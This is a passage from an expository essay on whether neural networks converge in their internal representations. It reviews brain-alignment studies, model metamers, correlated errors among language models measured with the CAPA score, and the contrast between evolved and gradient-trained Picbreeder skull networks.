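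Networks come to make the same mistakes as primates without matching recordings from primate brains any better, which resembles predictive irrelevance. The evidence is incomplete, though, because the recordings cover fewer than 200 sites in each area, and the prediction that behaviour will eventually match perfectly extrapolates far beyond the networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained.

### Size, training and kind of image

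Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood flow in small blocks of the brain called voxels, each containing many cells. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) used fMRI from eight people to test eight versions of DINOv3, the successor to the vision model DINOv2. In the largest version, the average score for the match with brain activity across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it. The match developed quickly in early visual areas but took much more training in areas at the front of the brain.

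Four of the versions were trained on the same 1.7 billion images and differed mainly in size. Going from 21 million to 1.1 billion weights raised the score from 0.096 to 0.107. The rise was consistent but small for a fiftyfold increase in size. A larger network also has more activations for W to use, so part of the rise may not come from a closer match.

The clearest evidence about what the networks learned comes from three versions with the same design, training method and number of images, one trained on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. Training improved the match with the brain in all three, but the version trained on ordinary photographs matched best, even in the earliest visual area. This supports part of the platonic hypothesis, since systems that see the same kind of world become more alike. It also implies that a capable network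 trained on another kind of world would resemble the brain less.

### Language models

Language models also resemble the brain, at least in that their activations predict fMRI recordings of people reading or listening. If capable systems converge on one model of the world, larger and better language models should predict these recordings more accurately. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* and concluded that the evidence supports this, although neither a model's size nor its skill at predicting words fully accounts for how well it matches the recordings.

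Comparisons between language models and brains give some reason to doubt that larger models process language more as the brain does. Antonello and co-authors found that predictions of brain activity improved with the logarithm of a model's size. But Lin and co-authors compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same architecture and number of activations. Once they controlled for the number of activations, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. A long list of random functions of a sentence can track simple properties that also affect the brain, such as the sentence's length, better than a short list can.

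Hosseini and co-authors found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions, although those models predicted text better. Studies conflict on whether training models to follow instructions improves the match. One study of 25 models found an average gain of 6 per cent, and another found no significant gain after controlling for model size. So language models and brains share some information about language, but it is doubtful that greater capability increases what they share.

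### Untrained networks

In vision, a network's architecture alone can produce some of its resemblance to the brain. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks matched recordings from monkey brains fairly well before any training, while vision transformers matched them less well at first and needed many more training images to catch up.

*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (April 2026) compared small networks with fMRI recordings of three people looking at 720 photographs. In V1, the first visual area of the cortex, untrained networks had an RSA score of 0.053, compared with 0.022 for normally trained ones, even though the untrained network classified images no better than chance. The untrained score was about equal to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling, 0.051, which is how well one person's distances matched the average of the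 other two people's.

This result has not held up, and the paper now opens with a note saying so. The networks were trained on pictures 32 pixels wide but tested on pictures 224 pixels wide. According to *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), the advantage disappeared when the test pictures were also 32 pixels wide. Brightness alone, a single number for each photograph, matched V1 as well as the untrained network did.

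In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, Leutenegger (2026), who also wrote the April paper, then traced the untrained network's advantage to the way he had prepared the recordings. Some voxels respond strongly to every photograph, which adds a common pattern to all the recordings. Suppose two photographs produce the patterns (1, −2, 1) and (−1, 2, −1) in three voxels, which have a correlation of −1. If we add the common pattern (5, 0, −5) to both, they become (6, −2, −4) and (4, 2, −6), and the correlation rises to 0.79. The distances between patterns then depend mostly on how strongly each photograph drives V1 as a whole. The untrained network's distances depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did, which made the untrained network look more like V1.

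Removing the common pattern reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. In recordings from eight other people, the untrained network did not come out ahead in any of 28 ways of doing the RSA with the usual preparation. In a test he had specified in advance, Leutenegger also predicted the recordings from the activations, and the trained network did better on both sets of recordings. But a baseline that used only brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. Since all of these networks were poor models of V1, their ranking is weak evidence about whether learning makes networks more like brains.

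### Inputs that a network cannot tell apart

A network can predict brain recordings well and still be insensitive to things that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this with pictures and sounds that produce nearly the same activations in a network. To make such a picture, called a model metamer, they started from an image of random noise and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a photograph did. Each later layer depends only on the one before, so the network gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

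Metamers are different inputs that a network represents in the same way, so they show which differences the network has discarded. For example, the state with both lamps off and the state with both lamps on are metamers for network P but not for network Q.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but for the last layers they did little better than guessing, and many of those images looked like noise. This happened with all ten vision networks in the main tests, including five trained on larger collections of images. Networks that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds. Three of the first five vision networks had ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain recordings, so a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that a network ignores the same things as people. Changes to training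 and architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still much harder to recognise than natural images.

Feather and colleagues also tested other networks on each network's metamers. The metamers that people failed to recognise were generally unrecognisable to other networks too. Each network had therefore learned to ignore some differences that neither people nor the other networks ignore, even though the task didn't require it to. This is evidence against convergence among the networks, but the metamers are unlike anything in the training data, so the networks could still agree closely about ordinary photographs.

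### Variation between biological circuits

Biological circuits may also reach the same result in different ways, although comparisons with the brain usually treat it as a single target. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. The versions differed in the strength of the connections and the properties of the cells, and some with very different settings produced almost the same rhythm. This can happen because a cell that receives 5 units of excitation and 3 of inhibition has the same net input as one that receives 9 and 7.

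The simulation shows that a range of settings can produce the same rhythm, but it doesn't show how much of that range living animals use. Keeping a rhythm is also a fairly simple goal, so the contravariance principle predicts that it has many solutions. Recognising objects might have fewer.

The rhythm consists of the cells' own activity, so the successful versions had similar activity but different underlying settings, like recurrent networks that have different weights but the same dynamics. The result is good evidence that similar activity doesn't require similar connections, but it can't show whether two brains that recognise the same chair represent it with different patterns of activity.

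## Evidence from behaviour: shared errors, and identical outputs from different internals

Researchers can compare language models by their answers even when companies keep the weights private. Simon's example of a bridge, whose materials we learn about only when it is overloaded, suggests comparing the wrong answers. When two models both answer correctly, we learn what the question required, but when both answer wrongly, we may learn something about the models. If mistakes do reflect internals, capable models with unrelated internals should make unrelated mistakes.

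### How often models make the same mistake

In practice, different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. In one collection, 71 models answered about 14,000 questions with four options each. The average pair matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In the other collection, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most of them with ten options. The average pair matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance, and every pair matched more often than chance.

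Shared origins account for part of this. In the larger collection, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and a shared base architecture about 8. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Agreement that close suggests an undisclosed common origin.

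Accuracy had a separate effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, estimated agreement was about 14 points higher in the smaller collection and 5 points higher in the larger one. In the larger collection, two models one standard deviation less accurate than average agreed almost as much as two average ones, so agreement rose mainly among the more accurate models.

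### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Looking only at questions that both models missed leaves out those that just one of them got right. Counting all the questions creates a different problem, because two accurate models agree often merely by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) address this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* with a score called CAPA. Like Cohen's kappa, it divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that is possible beyond chance, but it works out chance agreement from the models' accuracies. If these are a₁ and a₂ and each question has n options, then

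chance agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Here are two invented pairs of models, each answering 100 questions with four options.

| | Both models 90% accurate | Both models 50% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 86 | 40 |
| Only one right | 8 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same option | 4 | 24 |
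| Both wrong, different options | 2 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Chance agreement | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| CAPA | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The accurate pair agrees on 90 questions and the inaccurate pair on 64, but both reach the same share of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two difficult tests. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores. This trend appeared in all 14 subjects of one test, MMLU-Pro, and in most tasks in the other.

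The full version of CAPA uses the probability that a model gives to each option, not just the option it chooses. Suppose a model always gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest equally among the other three. If we compare it with an exact copy of itself, observed and chance agreement are both 0.41, so CAPA is 0. Identical models can therefore score as unrelated when their probabilities are spread out, and CAPA could rise because models become more confident, not more similar. Confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Goel and colleagues found the same rise when they counted only the chosen options. A measure of the distance between the models' full sets of probabilities showed no clear trend, but it doesn't correct for accuracy.

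Differences in question difficulty are another problem, since the formula assumes that unrelated models fail on unrelated questions. Suppose every model can answer 80 of 100 questions and has an even chance on each of the other 20. Two such models are each 90 per cent accurate, and their CAPA would be about 0.29 even if their answers to those 20 questions were independent. Goel and colleagues checked for this by grouping questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was nearly the same in each group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. This suggests that differences in difficulty don't account for the overall similarity, but it doesn't show whether similarity still rises with accuracy among questions of equal difficulty.

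### Newer models

If models made independent mistakes, combining many models' answers would cancel out most of the errors. Suppose we average N answers, and the errors in any two of them have a correlation of r. The average is then only as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on questions that ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Thirty answers from different models are then worth about 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

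Other tests gave similar results. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that handle both images and text, and estimated that together they were worth fewer than three independent voters. Family did matter there, with correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84 per cent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent correctly.

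*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a group of 15 frontier models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in one set and 6 of 200 in another. These shared failures were far more common than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model per provider. The counts are small, but they suggest that nearly every model fails on the same few questions.

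Shared errors can come from the uncertainty of the events being forecast, rather than from the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But if an event has a 30 per cent chance and two excellent forecasters both say so, their errors, measured as forecast minus outcome, will be identical whether or not the event happens. The comparison with people is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, provided that the human figures come from similar questions.

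These results show that newer models still share errors. The two surveys from 2025 remain the better evidence that more accurate models share more errors. Models that perform badly can also make similar errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found that the models that deviated most on its 62 tasks had very similar patterns of deviation, with an average correlation of 0.90, or 0.84 after allowing for differences between questions.

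### Why the errors coincide

Common training is the best-supported explanation for part of the similarity. Besides the effect of having the same developer, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models with extra training to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar examples for it. CAPA between a Falcon model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model of about the same size was 0.04 before this training and 0.17 after it. Between Llama and a Falcon model built on the Mamba design, it was only 0.02 before and 0.07 after, so architecture may matter too. This was a small set of comparisons.

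Models may also share errors because the questions lead them to the same wrong answer. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make the wrong options plausible, and a model that half-knows a subject is likely to choose the most plausible one. The mistake then depends more on the question than on the model. Similarly, a steel bridge and a timber bridge might both break in the middle when overloaded, because the strain is greatest there. So errors don't reveal internals as directly as Simon's example first suggests, and we may be able to predict some errors from the task.

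Mistakes in the answer key can create the trend for more accurate models to agree more often on their errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct. Two strong models might both be marked wrong on the same 40 questions, including those 20, on which both gave the true answer. If they match by chance on a third of the other 20, they agree on 67 per cent of their shared errors. Two weak models might both be marked wrong on the same 400 questions. Even if they also agreed on all 20 mismarked questions, and matched by chance on a third of the rest, they would agree on only 37 per cent.

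Flawed questions may explain some shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. If an easy question were mismarked, nearly all the models should have given the same answer, but at least 36 of the 37 did so on only seven of the 160. On the rest, the share of models choosing the most popular wrong answer varied widely, so ambiguous questions could still be part of the cause. On Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Flawed questions are less likely to explain this result, because for 98.4 per cent of all the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the marked answer.

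The remaining explanation for the shared errors is that the models' internals converge. Kim and colleagues suggest this as a mechanism, citing evidence that text embeddings can be translated from one model to another. But neither they nor Goel and colleagues compared the internals of the models whose errors they counted. A direct test would train many models on the same data and check whether pairs with more similar activations also share more errors. They might not, since the digit networks that learned their images in different orders had similar activations but were rarely wrong on the same image.

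On the estimation questions, errors in two answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, while errors in repeated answers from one model typically had a correlation of about 0.9. On a simple reading, roughly three-fifths of the variation in error comes from the question, another three-tenths from the particular model, and the rest from chance. Even for these small models, knowing the task predicts much of the error, and knowing which model gave the answer improves the prediction.

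### One picture from two networks

Researchers can compare internals directly by making two networks give the same outputs and then looking inside. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) did this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a point's position and returns the colour at that point, so the picture shows the network's entire input-output behaviour.

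Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then produced new pictures by altering the parents' networks, sometimes adding units. Visitors had no fixed target and chose whatever looked interesting. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent. The two networks produce pictures that look the same. To compare the internals, the researchers mapped each unit's activation at every point of the picture.

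In the evolved network's maps, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's maps were an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final output. When Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time, some changes to the evolved network opened the mouth or closed one eye, while every change to the trained network just distorted the picture.

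They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be separate affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations, including in large models. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent features apart.

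### What the difference could mean for learning

A strip of light shows why this might matter. Suppose the brightness at each position x should equal its distance from the centre. Two networks can compute this, with f again replacing negative numbers with zero:

unified: brightness = w × |x|, with w = 1

fractured: brightness = w₁ × f(−x) + w₂ × f(x), with both weights equal to 1

The unified and fractured networks have the same outputs at every position. If both are then trained on one new example, in which the brightness at position 3 should be 6, the unified network changes w to 2, which also gives 6 at position −3. The fractured network changes only w₂, so its brightness at −3 stays at 3. If the new strip is symmetrical, the unified network has learned both sides from one example. If only the right side has changed, the fractured network is correct and the unified one is now wrong at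 −3. An internal regularity therefore helps later learning when the new task shares it.

Kumar and colleagues argue that good internal structure would also help networks create new things and cope when training examples are scarce. Their direct evidence comes from changing weights, which is only a stand-in for learning a new task. The language models trained on facts about cities are better evidence about learning, because they did learn a new task and their internals affected how well they did on it.

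Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network in the skull comparison contained the same features in rotated form, spread over many units. They looked at the activations along different directions and changed the weights in random combinations, and the network still looked disorganised. The result also held for networks that use only f, and they report the same pattern for two other pictures.

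The comparison doesn't isolate the cause, however, because the two networks had very different outer environments before arriving at the same final task. The evolved network's ancestors had drawn many other pictures, and symmetry appeared in that lineage long before the skull did, whereas the trained network only ever had to draw the skull. An earlier experiment suggests that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent. When researchers used the evolutionary method with Picbreeder pictures as explicit targets, the resulting networks were larger than the originals, which hints at the same kind of fracture.

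A defender of the contravariance principle could also argue that drawing one picture is a very narrow task. For a network that had to draw thousands of skulls, learning symmetry once might be easier than learning each side separately. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and propose testing it, but they think more examples might only produce more fractured networks with lower error.

### What is unknown about large models

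Kumar and colleagues look for signs of fracture in the behaviour of language models. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. This suggests that its method of adding depended on what it was adding. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at chosen positions in a list but failed at the same task with words.

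These examples are weak evidence about internals. There were only three trials of each, and GPT-4o might have failed with words because it tends to write grammatical sentences, not because it has two separate replacement methods. The disappearance of the counting error is also ambiguous, because GPT-4 may have one general method for adding or enough separate methods to cover all the usual cases. Correct answers can't distinguish these possibilities, as the skulls show.

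*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as a gap between two kinds of equivalence, since two representations can match on everything researchers observe and still differ when someone intervenes on them. To test a large model this way, researchers could teach it a better way of doing arithmetic in physics problems, then check whether its arithmetic also improves in calculus. They would also need a way to measure fracture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) notes that fractured and unified representations are still difficult to study, and proposes a training method that rewards regular activation patterns. If that method improved later learning without changing a network's original accuracy, that would be much stronger evidence that the network's internal organisation matters.

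### The four combinations

Behaviour alone cannot show that two networks share internals that don't matter for prediction, because networks with different internals can give the same correct answers. The skull-drawing networks are a clear example, since their internals differ in ways that don't matter as long as the networks only have to draw the skull.

If networks share internals that affect their outputs, we would expect their errors to be correlated, and models from the same developer are the most likely examples. But if a tempting wrong option misleads almost any model, the task alone predicts the error, and we learn little about whether the models share internals. Agreement between models rises with accuracy, which fits convergence, but flawed or unusually tricky questions could produce some of that rise.

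Once someone changes a weight, the skull networks become an example of the remaining combination, in which internals vary and the variation matters. We can infer from the task what picture both networks drew before the change, but we need to know their internals to predict which one will still draw a symmetrical face afterwards. The language models trained on cities are another example.
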